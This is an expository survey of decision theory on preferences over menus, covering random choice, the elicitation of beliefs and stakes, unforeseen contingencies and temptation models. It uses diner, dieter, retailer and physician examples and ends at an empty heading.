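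Choices can at least show whether tonight's taste affects the ranking of tomorrow's menus. If it does, the agent will want to wait until tonight to book tomorrow's restaurant. *Randomly Evolving Tastes and Delayed Commitment* (2016) covers such agents, whose tastes persist from one period to the next, and still obtains unique beliefs and a unique discount factor.

### Observable events that carry information about tastes

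Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses public events instead. A retailer signs a contract today about tomorrow's order from a supplier. By tomorrow the retailer will know privately whether demand is high or low, and everyone will know whether consumer confidence is high or low. The contract can offer the retailer one menu of quantities if confidence is high and another if it is low. To predict the order, the supplier needs to know how likely the retailer thinks high demand is, not just how the retailer ranks contracts.

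Take a large quantity that suits high demand and a small one that suits low demand. The contract offers two lotteries over these quantities, whatever the level of confidence, and the retailer picks one after learning what demand is. We can improve the lottery that is more likely to deliver the large quantity, raising its chance of doing so by δ if confidence is high or by ε if confidence is low. (Here δ is just a change in probability.) The improvement only matters if demand is high, so the retailer is indifferent between the two changes when

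φ(H) · μ(h|H) · δ = φ(L) · μ(h|L) · ε.

Here φ gives the probabilities of high confidence (H) and low confidence (L), and μ(h|H) is the retailer's probability of high demand given high confidence. The method avoids the problem of stakes because the extra profit from the large quantity would appear on both sides and so cancels.

Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely, and the retailer would exchange one percentage point under high confidence for two under low confidence. High demand must then be twice as likely when confidence is high. If a similar trade for the small quantity shows that low demand is a third as likely when confidence is high, we can solve for x, the probability of high demand when confidence is low:

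2x + (1 − x)/3 = 1, so x = 0.4.

The probability of high demand when confidence is high is therefore 0.8. The calculation needs trades between the two levels of confidence, so knowing only how the retailer ranks menus under each level wouldn't have been enough.

If confidence carried no information about demand, both ratios would be 1, and the equation would hold for every x. Sadowski's Relevant Objective States axiom rules out this case. Under this axiom, if adding menu A to menu B is an improvement under some observable state, the agent can't be indifferent between A and B under every observable state. Suppose A is better for high demand, B is better for low demand, and the retailer is indifferent between them when confidence is high. When confidence is low, high demand is less likely, so the retailer should prefer B. A retailer who is indifferent in both cases violates the axiom. Sadowski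 proves that, for given φ, the axiom holds if and only if the conditional probabilities are unique and the utilities have a common scale. The observer needs at least as many observable states as there are tastes.

The axiom concerns only choices, so a single pair of menus could refute it. The method also assumes that confidence affects the retailer's beliefs about demand but not the profit from a given order once demand is known. Sadowski shows that this assumption places no restriction on choices between contracts, so no such choice could refute it. The same retailer might instead think high and low demand equally likely regardless of confidence, but have twice as much at stake in meeting high demand when confidence is high, and a third as much in meeting low demand.

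The answer is also sensitive to φ. If the observer puts the probability of high confidence at 60% when it is actually 50%, the same trades imply that the probability of high demand when confidence is low is 70% instead of 40%. A public forecast that the retailer accepts would determine φ, and Sadowski also has a theorem for eliciting φ from choice.

### Beliefs by proxy

Tsakas solves the wife's problem by asking her about a proxy, something related to her husband's recovery. Suppose the husband is in a clinical trial where he has an equal chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo, and the wife doesn't know which he received. The observer asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't. Each answer earns her money for accuracy only if its condition comes true. So when she considers an answer, her husband's health is fixed, and so is the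 value of a dollar to her.

Say she answers 80% and 40%. Her overall probability that he got the drug has to be 50%, so if y is her probability that he recovers,

0.8y + 0.4(1 − y) = 0.5, so y = 0.25.

The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Half of all patients get the placebo, so she gives him a 10% chance of recovery if he does. Since a placebo shouldn't change his prospects, she would have given him the same chance without the trial. The insurance choice then implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

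The method rests on four conditions:

- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had.
- Some outcome of the trial, here the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
- She accepts the 50% chance of receiving the drug.
- Her answers differ depending on whether he recovers. (With more than two states, the answers for the different states must be linearly independent.)

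Ordinary choices can test the last condition if we grant the first, but they can't verify the first three. Tsakas compares this to using instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with a more plausible one about a carefully chosen variable. It is much easier to believe that the wife doesn't care about the drug itself than that she doesn't care about her husband's health. If the drug might have a placebo effect, the observer can choose another proxy, such as a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery.

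The arithmetic is the same as Sadowski's. The retailer's trades imply a two-thirds chance that confidence is high if demand is high, and a one-quarter chance if demand is low. Since the overall chance of high confidence is one-half, the probability of high demand is 60%. But anyone can see whether the husband has recovered, while only the diner knows which dish the diner wants, so an observer can't make a payment depend on the diner's taste. Sadowski's contracts avoid this difficulty by letting the agent choose after learning its taste.

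Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, uses just one extra question to find out only whether a reported probability is too high, too low or accurate. A Democrat has reported a probability that the Democratic candidate will win an election, under a scoring rule that rewards accuracy with a better chance of a prize. The observer then offers a choice between two coin tosses. One either gives the Democrat the prize and sends a donation to the candidate's campaign, or does neither. The other does exactly one of the two. The donation makes a win more likely, so someone who wants the prize and the donation to go together must value the prize more if the candidate wins, and therefore reported too high a probability. Someone who prefers to separate them reported too low a probability, and indifference means the report was accurate.

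A question like this could test the assumption about money in the diner's case. Suppose a steak lunch makes the diner more likely to want chicken in the evening. If the diner prefers a coin toss between "lunch and a dollar" and "neither" to a coin toss between "lunch" and "a dollar", then the diner values a dollar more when wanting chicken. The test itself assumes that lunch changes the probabilities of the two tastes and not the value of money given either taste.

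### Asking the agent to compare its moods

According to Tsakas, Edi Karni's 1999 method for eliciting beliefs uses bets so large that differences in stakes between states stop mattering, so the payments must be enormous or hypothetical. In *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, Karni and Safra (2016) deal with private tastes by combining the ranking of menus with hypothetical comparisons across "states of mind". One of their examples is a person who would rather hear Beethoven's Ninth in a good mood than Mozart's Requiem when depressed.

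We could ask the diner to imagine being equally likely to want steak or chicken, and to say which dish would be better to order in advance. In the first account, steak has an average utility of (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and chicken has (4 + 8)/2 = 6, so the diner should be indifferent. In the second, the averages are 9.2 and 4.4, so the diner should choose steak. Because the question fixes the probabilities, the answer depends only on the stakes. Karni and Safra prove that the probabilities are unique if the hypothetical comparisons and the menu preference both satisfy the usual axioms and agree with each other, and if every state of mind matters to the agent's choices.

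The diner can't choose which mood to be in, so, as Karni and Safra acknowledge, the diner can only express these preferences in words. An observer can check some of what the diner says against the diner's choices between menus, which imply how the diner must rank two hypothetical lotteries that differ in only one mood. But a diner who exaggerates how much dinner matters in one mood, by the same factor for every dish, will pass this check, because the exaggeration leaves every comparison within that mood unchanged. The observer will then underestimate the mood's probability.

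## Adding the choices made from the menu

A record of the diner's orders can show which of the two accounts is right when choices between menus cannot, because the diner orders steak on 90% of evenings under one account and 50% under the other. Economists call such a record a random choice rule. For each menu x and each option b on it, the rule gives the probability λ(b, x) that the agent picks b from x. The choice is random only to the observer, since the diner knows each evening which dish they want.

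### Random expected utility

Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, worked out which random choice rules could come from an agent whose later preference varies but always follows expected utility. In their model, a utility function is drawn at random and the agent picks the best lottery under it. The frequency with which the agent chooses lottery b from a menu is therefore the probability of drawing a utility function that makes b the best lottery on that menu.

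A random choice rule fits this model if and only if it meets four conditions. Adding lotteries to a menu never makes the agent more likely to choose one that was already there. The agent never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. Mixing every lottery on a menu with the same further lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice frequencies unchanged. And when we mix two menus, the choice frequencies change continuously with the proportions.

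The condition about mixing in a further lottery is a version of independence, so people who behave as in Allais's paradox violate it.

The model makes no prediction when two lotteries tie for best. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Supplement to “Random Expected Utility”*, let the agent break ties with a second utility function, drawn at random, that ranks only the tied lotteries. Suppose an agent has one fixed taste over three prizes, and two lotteries tie. If the second utility function is equally likely to point in any direction, the agent picks each lottery half the time. An agent with two equally likely tastes, each favoring a different lottery, can produce the same even split.

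Some random utility without ties always reproduces the same record. In this example, it puts half its probability on each side of the agent's true direction, closer than any positive angle, which no ordinary (countably additive) probability distribution can do. Ahn and Sarver avoid this oddity by allowing only finitely many states and keeping tie-breaking separate:

λ(b, x) = Σ p(s) · τ(b, x, s), with the sum over all states s.

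Here τ is 1 if b alone is best in state s and 0 if something else on the menu is better. If b ties for best, τ is the share of the time that the agent chooses b. The observer can detect a tie by improving one of the lotteries very slightly. An agent that was breaking a tie by tossing a coin will now always choose the improved lottery, while an agent with two tastes will still choose each lottery half the time.

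Agents may also randomise on purpose. In *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018), the agent prefers some mixture of the options to any one of them, so its choice frequencies reflect the mixture it wants rather than the probabilities of different tastes. For example, a diner might always choose chicken over steak, but toss a coin between steak and fish when fish is added to the menu. Adding fish raises the frequency of steak from zero to one half, which violates Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions. Deliberate randomisation of this kind always produces such a violation on some menu, so an observer who sees choices from enough menus can detect it.

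### How often, but not how much

If the agent fits the random expected-utility model, one well-chosen menu is enough to identify the probability of every state. Ahn and Sarver take a disc of lotteries like the one used to locate the states, and put on the menu only the lotteries on its edge that the states' arrows point to. Each lottery is the unique best choice in its own state, so the agent picks it exactly as often as that state occurs. In the diner example, the menu of steak and chicken is already enough to identify the probabilities.

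The frequencies identify the probabilities, but not how much the choice of dish matters on each kind of evening, so they can't determine which menu the diner would rather have. Suppose the diner orders steak 90% of the time, and a restaurant can serve only one dish. With the original utilities, {steak} is worth 9.2 and {chicken} 4.4, so the restaurant should serve steak. If we multiply both utilities on the chicken evening by 20, the orders stay the same, but {steak} is worth 13 and {chicken} 19.6. The restaurant should now serve chicken, because the rare evenings when the diner wants it matter more than all the others.

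Even the probabilities depend on the assumption of expected utility. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) gives an example of choices that fit the random expected-utility model perfectly but also fit a random mixture of preferences that violate expected utility. Passing Gul and Pesendorfer's tests therefore doesn't prove that the agent's later preferences follow expected utility. Lin suggests observing choices from several menus jointly, which in some cases restores uniqueness. For the diner, this would mean finding out what they would order from two different menus on the same evening, instead of recording each menu's frequencies separately.

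### Two conditions that link the stages

Choices between menus and later choices from them each give a list of states, and nothing so far requires the two lists to match. Ahn and Sarver assume that the menu preference is represented by a weighted sum with positive weights and that the later choices follow random expected utility, with finitely many states in each. They then add two conditions that make the lists match.

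Their Axiom 1 requires that if adding an option makes a menu strictly better, the agent must sometimes choose that option from the enlarged menu. Given the monotonicity conditions on both stages, this is equivalent to what they call consequentialism, the condition that an agent who makes the same choices with the same frequencies from two menus must be indifferent between them. Axiom 1 implies this because the options that the agent never chooses can be removed one at a time without changing the frequencies of the remaining options or, by Axiom 1, the menu's value. Both menus shrink to the same options, so they must be equally good.

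Axiom 2 is a partial converse of Axiom 1. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses b when we add it to menu x, and would still sometimes choose any lottery close enough to b from any menu close enough to x. Then adding b to x must make the menu strictly better. The full converse would drop the condition on nearby lotteries and menus, which would make it too strong. If a restaurant lists the same steak under two names, the diner may order either, but removing one of the names does no harm. Axiom 2 doesn't apply to the duplicate steak, because the diner would never order it if it came with a 1% chance of an empty plate.

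Ahn and Sarver prove that a single set of states, probabilities and utilities explains both stages if and only if both axioms hold. Axiom 1 ensures that every state behind the menu preference also occurs when the diner orders, and Axiom 2 ensures the reverse. We build the joint representation by taking the probabilities from the orders and adjusting the stakes to fit the menu preference. For example, if we start from weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and then see the diner order steak half the time, we get the account with equal probabilities and unequal stakes.

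### Which comparisons become meaningful

The joint representation is almost completely unique. If utilities u and probabilities p explain both stages, then utilities v and probabilities q also explain them if and only if, after any relabelling of the states,

v(b, s) = α · u(b, s) + β(s) and q(s) = p(s),

and ties break in the same way. The positive factor α is now the same in every state. With menu choices alone, each state had its own factor.

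Removing steak from {steak, chicken} lowers the menu's value by 5.4, and removing chicken lowers it by 0.6. Each loss is an average over all evenings, including those when the diner wouldn't have missed the dish. If we also know how often the diner orders a dish, dividing its loss by that frequency gives the loss on an evening when the diner wants it.

| How often the diner orders steak | Loss without steak, when wanting steak | Loss without chicken, when wanting chicken |
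|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 |
| 70% | 7.7 | 2 |
| 50% | 10.8 | 1.2 |

A cook who sees steak ordered half the time can conclude that running out of steak when the diner wants steak is nine times as bad for the diner as running out of chicken when the diner wants chicken. Ahn and Sarver describe a similar case, in which a planner wants to know how bad it would be to withdraw an option after the agent's taste has become clear.

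We still can't meaningfully compare utility levels across states, because β(s) is free in each state. We can add 100 to the utility of every dish on evenings when the diner wants chicken without changing which menu they choose or which dish they order. So we can't tell whether the diner is happier on those evenings or on evenings when they want steak, even if they get the dish they want on both. We also can't compare two diners' utilities, since each diner has a separate α.

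The theorem also assumes that the diner's beliefs match the frequencies. Suppose the diner chose menus expecting to want steak 90% of the time, with equal stakes, and then wanted it only half the time. The joint representation describes this person as someone who correctly expected an even split and cares much more about steak. No frequency strictly between 0 and 1 could contradict the menu choices, because the stakes can always be adjusted to fit. The two axioms test whether the agent anticipated the right tastes, but not whether it assigned them the right probabilities.

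Ahn and Sarver defend this as a choice of normalisation. They consider the "physical benchmark of observed choices" a better basis for probabilities than the usual assumption that utility is the same in every state. Their view is reasonable for a diner who has had years to learn their own habits, but much less convincing for somebody choosing a first pension plan.

### Tastes the agent overlooked

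Suppose the diner is indifferent to adding fish to {steak, chicken}. But when all three are on the menu, they order steak on 72% of evenings, chicken on 8% and fish on 20%, and they would still sometimes order fish even if it were slightly worse. This violates Axiom 2. When comparing the menus, the diner gave no weight to a taste that leads them to order fish one evening in five.

If Axiom 1 holds, whether or not Axiom 2 does, the states behind the menu preference are some or all of the states behind the later choices. Ahn and Sarver call any states missing from the menu preference unforeseen contingencies. The orders identify the probability of every state, including the unforeseen ones. Among the foreseen states, the diner's beliefs are again the observed frequencies, here 72/80 = 0.9 and 8/80 = 0.1. But the stakes in the fish state, meaning how much the diner minds going without fish,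 remain unknown because the diner's menu choices never took that state into account.

This test partly answers whether an agent described by a list of subjective states has overlooked anything, a question on which Dekel and colleagues remained agnostic. But it can't distinguish a taste that never occurred to the diner from one the diner considered and dismissed as impossible, since both lead to the same menu choices and orders. The observer might remark, before the diner picks a menu, that people sometimes want fish. If this uninformative remark makes the diner willing to pay for fish, they probably hadn't thought they might want it.

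The result also covers only contingencies of which the agent has no inkling. The diner who overlooked fish, for example, places no extra value on flexibility. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that a more realistic agent might have a partial sense that its understanding is incomplete, but they leave that case open. Kreps had this case in mind in 1992.

Menu preferences may also change between the observations. Ahn and Sarver themselves point out that once the diner has ordered fish, they know they sometimes want it, and will probably value it the next time they choose a restaurant. If the observer collects some menu choices before that evening and some after, the data mix two different menu preferences. Ahn and Sarver reply that this problem seems to affect every choice-based model of unforeseen contingencies, which is true but doesn't help the observer interpret the data.

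One precaution is to collect all the choices between menus before the first order. But the observer still needs many evenings to measure the frequencies, and by then the diner might have developed a new taste for fish rather than overlooked an existing one when choosing between menus. Observing many diners once each would take less time, but pooled frequencies can mislead, especially if people's tastes affect which menus they face, as *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) warns.

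### Options valued but never chosen

In the opposite mismatch, a diner might pay more for a restaurant that serves lobster but never order it, which violates Axiom 1. If Axiom 2 still holds, the states behind the menu preference include all those behind the later choices, and possibly others. Ahn and Sarver suggest that such an agent has a pure preference for freedom of choice, and they leave the resulting model for future work.

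The diner may like having the choice for its own sake, or may have wrongly expected to want lobster. Ahn and Sarver mention an agent that keeps salad available but always chooses steak, and say that its expectation of wanting salad may have been mistaken. The two explanations lead to different advice, because a diner who enjoys having lobster on the menu gets what they pay for every evening, while one with a mistaken forecast is wasting money. Showing the diner a record of their past orders could distinguish the two. A mistaken diner should then stop paying for lobster, while one who likes having the choice should carry on.

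### When the agent learns facts

The diner may have fixed tastes but learn something before ordering, such as whether the fish is fresh. Lu (2016), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, proved that an observer can identify the agent's private information in this case from its choices. The options in Lu's model are acts, whose outcomes depend on some fact about the world.

Suppose fish is worth 1 if it is fresh and 0 if it isn't, and steak is always worth 0.5. Before ordering, the diner glances at the plates leaving the kitchen. Half the time this leaves them 90% sure that the fish is fresh, and half the time only 30% sure. The observer can discover these beliefs and how often each occurs by offering fish against a sure outcome worth t. The diner always takes the fish if t is below 0.3, takes it half the time if t is between 0.3 and 0.9, and never takes it if t is above 0.9. The frequency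 of choosing fish therefore drops at the diner's two possible beliefs, and the size of each drop is how often that belief occurs. If more than two facts are possible, the observer repeats this with different bets. Lu proves that choices between pairs of acts are always enough.

The same method gives the value of a menu. We add the sure outcome worth t to {fish, steak} and record how often the diner still chooses one of the two dishes. The diner always does so if t is below 0.5, does so half the time if t is between 0.5 and 0.9, and never does so if t is above 0.9. The average of this frequency over all t from 0 to 1 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. This equals the menu's value to the diner, who will order fish worth 0.9 half the time and steak worth 0.5 the other half.

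We can also work out choice frequencies from menu values. For t between 0.5 and 0.9, the menu {fish, steak, sure outcome} is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × t. Raising t by a small amount raises the menu's value by half as much, because the diner chooses the sure outcome half the time. Lu compares this to Hotelling's lemma in economics, by which a firm's profit rises with the price of its product at a rate equal to the amount it produces.

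Lu learns more from later choices than Gul and Pesendorfer do because the diner's tastes are fixed. The sure outcome has the same utility whatever the diner saw in the kitchen, so it serves as a common unit, like the dollar in the rebate on chicken. The usual doubts about a utility that doesn't vary with the state of the world apply here too, and Lu acknowledges them, particularly for health insurance.

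This common unit also lets an observer detect mistaken forecasts that Ahn and Sarver's model would explain by adjusting the stakes. Suppose the diner's menu choices imply a value of 0.6 for {fish} and 0.7 for {fish, steak}. But the diner learns nothing from the glance at the kitchen, so they stay 60% sure that the fish is fresh and always order it. Their orders therefore imply that {fish, steak} is worth only 0.6. An earlier version of the paper, Lu (2015), calls this prospective overconfidence, because the agent overvalues flexibility by expecting information that doesn't arrive. In the opposite case, prospective underconfidence, later choices vary more than the menu choices implied.

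Whichever label applies, the observer needs to know whether the fish was fresh each time to tell at which stage the diner is mistaken about the world. If the diner is well calibrated, the fish will be fresh on 90% of the evenings when they are 90% sure it is. Lu gives a test of calibration for agents with fixed tastes, and Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, extends the approach to agents whose tastes and beliefs both vary.

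### Information and the fear of hindsight

*Scrutiny and Conservatism* combines Lu's approach with a menu preference that doesn't always favour longer menus. A physician decides which treatments to make available, sees a diagnostic report, and then treats the patient. Afterwards, others learn the patient's true condition and compare the result with the best available treatment for it. The physician values menu x at

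V(x) = (1 + K) · I(x) − K · H(x).

I(x) is the expected result when the physician chooses using the report. H(x) is the expected result of choosing with perfect hindsight. K measures how much the physician dreads the comparison.

In the paper's example, a patient is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. After the report, the physician is equally likely to be 60% or 40% sure that the patient is type 1.

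| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

Without the experimental treatment, I is 6 and H is 8, so the menu is worth 6 − 2K. Adding it raises I to 6.5 and H to 10, so the menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. A physician with K above 1/3 therefore prefers the menu without the experimental treatment, although the treatment would improve the average result.

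Menu choices alone don't identify K. A physician with K = 1 who relies on this report ranks every menu the same way as a physician with K = 3 who gets the same report half the time and otherwise learns the patient's type for certain. For the second physician, informed choice is worth the average of the first physician's I(x) and H(x). Multiplying this average by 4 and subtracting 3H(x) gives 2I(x) − H(x), which is the first physician's formula. In general, the menu preference identifies the lowest possible K and the least informative reports that go with it. Any other explanation of the preference has reports that are at least as informative and a K that is at least as high.

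Treatment choices separate the two physicians because they depend on information but not on K. Once the menu is fixed, the result the physician could have had with perfect hindsight doesn't depend on the treatment chosen, so the best choice is the treatment with the highest expected result. We can offer each physician a choice between the experimental treatment and a sure result worth 10. The physician with K = 1 has only the report, so the experimental treatment is worth at most 0.6 × 14 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 7.4, and this physician never chooses it. The other physician chooses it a quarter of the time, when certain that the patient is type 1. Once treatment choices have identified a physician's information, the menu preference determines K, provided the physician sometimes prefers a shorter menu.

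Ahn and Sarver's consequentialism fails for these physicians. Suppose the menu contains the established and standard treatments, and we add one worth 20 to type 1 and −20 to type 2. With the report, the new treatment is never worth more than 4, so a physician who relies on the report never chooses it. But adding it raises H from 8 to 13 and so lowers the menu's value by 5K.

*Scrutiny and Conservatism* therefore links the stages with two other conditions. First, menu choices and treatment choices must imply the same ranking of single treatments. Second, the physician must weakly prefer menu x to menu y whenever the treatment choices show that x is worth at least as much as y under informed choice and that, for each type of patient, y contains a treatment at least as good as any in x.

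## When a smaller menu is preferred

A physician who fears regretting a choice later may pay to keep a treatment off the list of options, and a dieter may pay extra to eat at a restaurant that serves no cake. Dekel and colleagues dropped Kreps's monotonicity condition for most of their 2001 paper, partly because an agent may want to commit itself, either to avoid temptation or for strategic reasons.

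An agent can prefer a smaller menu for strategic reasons, without any weakness of will. Suppose a shopkeeper's customers pay full price if they know that no discount is possible, but otherwise hold out until they get one. The shopkeeper then prefers the menu {refuse} to {refuse, give in}, and finds {refuse, give in} no better than {give in}. A dieter who can never resist cake ranks {salad}, {salad, cake} and {cake} in the same way, so an observer can't infer a craving from this ranking alone.

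### States that count against a menu

Without monotonicity, some weights in the additive formula can be negative. For the dieter who expects to crave cake, the weight on that craving is negative, so the better a menu satisfies the craving, the less the dieter wants the menu now.

We can define the sign of a state without assuming a sum. Take two menus whose best utilities differ in only one state. The state is positive if, for some such pair, the agent prefers the menu with the higher utility in that state, and negative if, for some such pair, it prefers the menu with the lower one. A state can be both. If an agent multiplies the best utilities in two states, and utility in the second can be above or below zero, a gain in the first improves some menus and spoils others. Independence rules this out, because each state then has a single fixed weight. (With infinitely many states and weights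 of both signs, the sum also requires the stronger continuity axiom that Dekel and colleagues added in 2007.)

For menus of options whose outcomes are certain, even an additive representation doesn't determine a state's sign. Example 3 in the 2001 paper has three options and five possible states.

| Option | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
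| b3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Here a₁ is the highest utility a menu offers in state s₁, a₂ is the highest it offers in s₂, and so on. In one representation, which uses four of the states, a menu's value is 2a₁ + 5a₂ − 3a₃ + a₄. In another, which uses three, its value is −a₁ + 6a₂ + 3a₅.

| Menu | Four states | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| {b1, b2} | 9 | 11 |
| All three | 8 | 10 |
| {b1, b3} | 7 | 7 |
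| {b1} | 6 | 6 |
| {b2} | 4 | 5 |
| {b2, b3} | 3 | 4 |
| {b3} | 1 | 1 |

The four-state and three-state versions rank the menus in the same order, but s₁ has a weight of 2 in the four-state version and −1 in the three-state version. Choosing different weights for the same states wouldn't make the signs agree, because the agent likes having b3 added to {b1} but dislikes having it added to {b1, b2}. In the four-state version, adding b3 to {b1} raises the best utility by 2 in s₁ and by 1 in s₃, while adding it to {b1, b2} raises each by 1. The weights must therefore satisfy 2w₁ + w₃ > 0 and w₁ + w₃ < 0, which is possible only if w₁ is positive. In the three-state version, adding b3 to {b1, b2} raises the best utility only in s₁, so w₁ must be negative.

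We can resolve the conflict between the two representations by offering the agent lotteries. Suppose the agent maximizes expected utility, with these numbers as its utilities, and must choose between b2 and a lottery with a 70% chance of b1 and a 30% chance of b3. The lottery's expected utility is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 in both representations. The agent takes the lottery if the four-state representation is right, because b2 then has a utility of 4, and takes b2 if the three-state representation is right, because b2 then has a utility of 5.

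The uniqueness theorem for menus of lotteries doesn't assume monotonicity, so only one set of states can fit all the agent's choices, even if the agent prefers some smaller menus. Once we know the states, we can find the sign of each, such as s₁, by cutting a thin cap off the disc of lotteries in its direction. The agent prefers the whole disc if s₁ is positive, and the disc without the cap if s₁ is negative.

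### One temptation

Models of temptation give negative states a specific meaning. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, survey such models and trace the preference for commitment to a wish to eliminate temptations from future menus. The model in Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, has one positive state and one negative state:

V(x) = max [u(b) + v(b)] − max v(b), with each maximum over all b in x.

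Here u is the commitment utility, which ranks menus with a single option, and v measures how tempting each option is. An agent that chooses b from a menu gets u(b) minus the difference between the highest v on the menu and v(b). Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this difference as the cost of self-control. It is zero when the menu has only one option. The formula suggests that the agent will choose the option with the highest u + v, as a compromise between what it would have committed to and what tempts it.

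| Option | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cake | 2 | 3 | 5 |

This dieter values {salad} at 6, {cake} at 2 and {salad, cake} at 6 − 3 = 3. With both on the menu, the dieter eats the salad, but resisting the cake lowers the menu's value by 3. If the cake's v were 5, its u + v would be 7, so the dieter would eat the cake and the menu would be worth 7 − 5 = 2, the same as {cake}.

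Preferences over menus have this form if and only if they satisfy weak order, continuity, independence and a new axiom, set betweenness, which says that if x is at least as good as y, then x ∪ y is no better than x and no worse than y. The axiom follows if an option the agent doesn't choose can never help, and only the most tempting option on the menu does harm. Suppose that, facing x ∪ y, the agent would choose something from x while craving something from y. Removing y can only reduce the temptation, so x is at least as good as the combined menu. With y alone, the agent would face the same temptation without the option it would have chosen, so y is no better than the combined menu.

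An observer can measure how tempting a dish is even if the dieter never eats it. Suppose we replace the cake with a lottery that gives cake with 90% probability and fries with 10%, and the dieter still chooses the salad. If v is 3 for cake and 4 for fries, the lottery's v is 3.1, so the menu's value falls from 3 to 2.9.

If an agent sometimes exercises self-control, and sometimes but not always wants to commit, then u and v are unique up to a common positive factor and separate additive constants. The dieter is indifferent between {salad, cake} and committing to a lottery with a one-quarter chance of salad and a three-quarters chance of cake. Resisting cake therefore lowers the dieter's utility by three quarters as much as having to eat cake instead of salad would, whatever the units of utility. For an agent that always gives in, u and v can be rescaled separately. Such an agent also violates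 continuity, because adding a cake slightly less tempting than the salad does no harm, but adding one slightly more tempting makes the menu as bad as cake alone.

Menu choices alone don't establish the predicted order. The value of 3 would also fit someone who eats salad without effort a quarter of the time and can't resist cake the rest of the time, since 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. *Costly Self‐Control and Random Self‐Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) shows that every preference in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, even when the temptation is random, can also be represented this second way, with an agent who never resists temptation but is unsure which one will arise.

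Gul and Pesendorfer derive their prediction by having the agent rank pairs, each made up of a menu and a choice from it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that no choice could reveal some of these rankings. If an agent picks a from {a, b, c}, its choices can't show whether it would rather have picked b or c. This objection seems right, and a record of what the agent actually orders would be better evidence.

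### Sweet and salty snacks

Set betweenness excludes some ordinary kinds of temptation. Suppose a dieter wants to eat broccoli but might crave something sweet or something salty. Adding cake to {broccoli} makes the menu worse, and so does adding chips. Adding both could easily make it worse still. But the menu with both snacks is the union of {broccoli, cake} and {broccoli, chips}, so set betweenness implies it can't be worse than both of those menus.

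In the 2009 paper, Dekel and colleagues describe two dieters who rank these menus in the plausible way, using the same numbers for both.

| Option | u | v₁ (salty craving) | v₂ (sweet craving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cake | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chips | 0 | 6 | 0 |

One dieter will have just one of the two cravings, each with probability one half. This dieter gives in half the time when the menu has one snack and always when it has both, and so values {broccoli} at 3, broccoli with either snack at 1.5, and all three at 0. The other dieter has both cravings at once and always eats the broccoli, but resisting each snack takes effort, so this dieter values the same menus at 3, −1 and −5.

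We can tell the two dieters apart by offering {cake}, which is worth 0 to both. The dieter with one craving prefers {broccoli, cake}, and the dieter with both prefers to commit to cake. The second preference looks odd, and it arises because giving in to one craving doesn't spare this dieter the disutility of the other. Dekel and colleagues themselves question this feature.

Set betweenness combined with independence also rules out some compromises. A dieter might prefer {broccoli, frozen yogurt} to {frozen yogurt}, hoping to eat broccoli, and also want yogurt added to {broccoli, ice cream} so that giving in would be less fattening. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, if adding broccoli improves {frozen yogurt}, the dieter must be certain to choose broccoli over yogurt, so adding yogurt to a menu that includes broccoli can only add temptation.

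Uncertainty about the strength of the craving can explain both preferences. Let broccoli, yogurt and ice cream have commitment utilities of 6, 4 and 0, and temptation utilities of 0, 6 and 8. If the craving strikes half the time, {broccoli, ice cream} is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × (8 − 8) = 3. Adding yogurt raises this to ½ × 6 + ½ × (10 − 8) = 4, because the dieter eats yogurt when the craving strikes.

The general formula in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* covers all these dieters:

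V(x) = Σ q(i) · max [u(b) − cᵢ(b, x)], where the sum is over all cases i and each maximum is over all b in x.

The numbers q(i) are positive and add up to one. Each case i has its own set of temptations, and the cost cᵢ(b, x) is the sum, over those temptations, of how far b falls short of the most tempting option on the menu. The commitment utility u is the same in every case, so it can serve as a common unit, as money did for the diner whose probabilities we wanted to find. Dekel and colleagues note that the representation is identified if u, the temptation utilities and a constant are linearly independent, which requires at least four prizes when there are two temptations.

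An agent with a finite additive representation fits this formula if and only if it meets two further conditions. First, every menu must contain an option that the agent would be at least as happy to commit to as to keep the whole menu, so flexibility as such has no value. The second condition assumes that an option improves a menu only if the agent sometimes chooses it. It applies when adding b, or some option arbitrarily close to b, improves a menu. If the best commitment in that menu, or in any smaller menu contained in it, is better than b, the agent must strictly prefer that commitment to the same menu with b added, because it expects to choose b some of the time.

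Set betweenness combines two restrictions that apply whenever menu x is at least as good as menu y. The first, that x is at least as good as x ∪ y, limits the agent to one positive state. The second, that x ∪ y is at least as good as y, limits the agent to one negative state. The dieter with two simultaneous cravings has one positive state and two negative ones, and the yogurt eater has two positive states and one negative.

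Even the general formula doesn't cover some dieters. Someone who feels virtuous about choosing yogurt when ice cream is available may prefer the menu {yogurt, ice cream} to a menu with only one of them, which violates the condition that flexibility has no value.

### Comparing two agents

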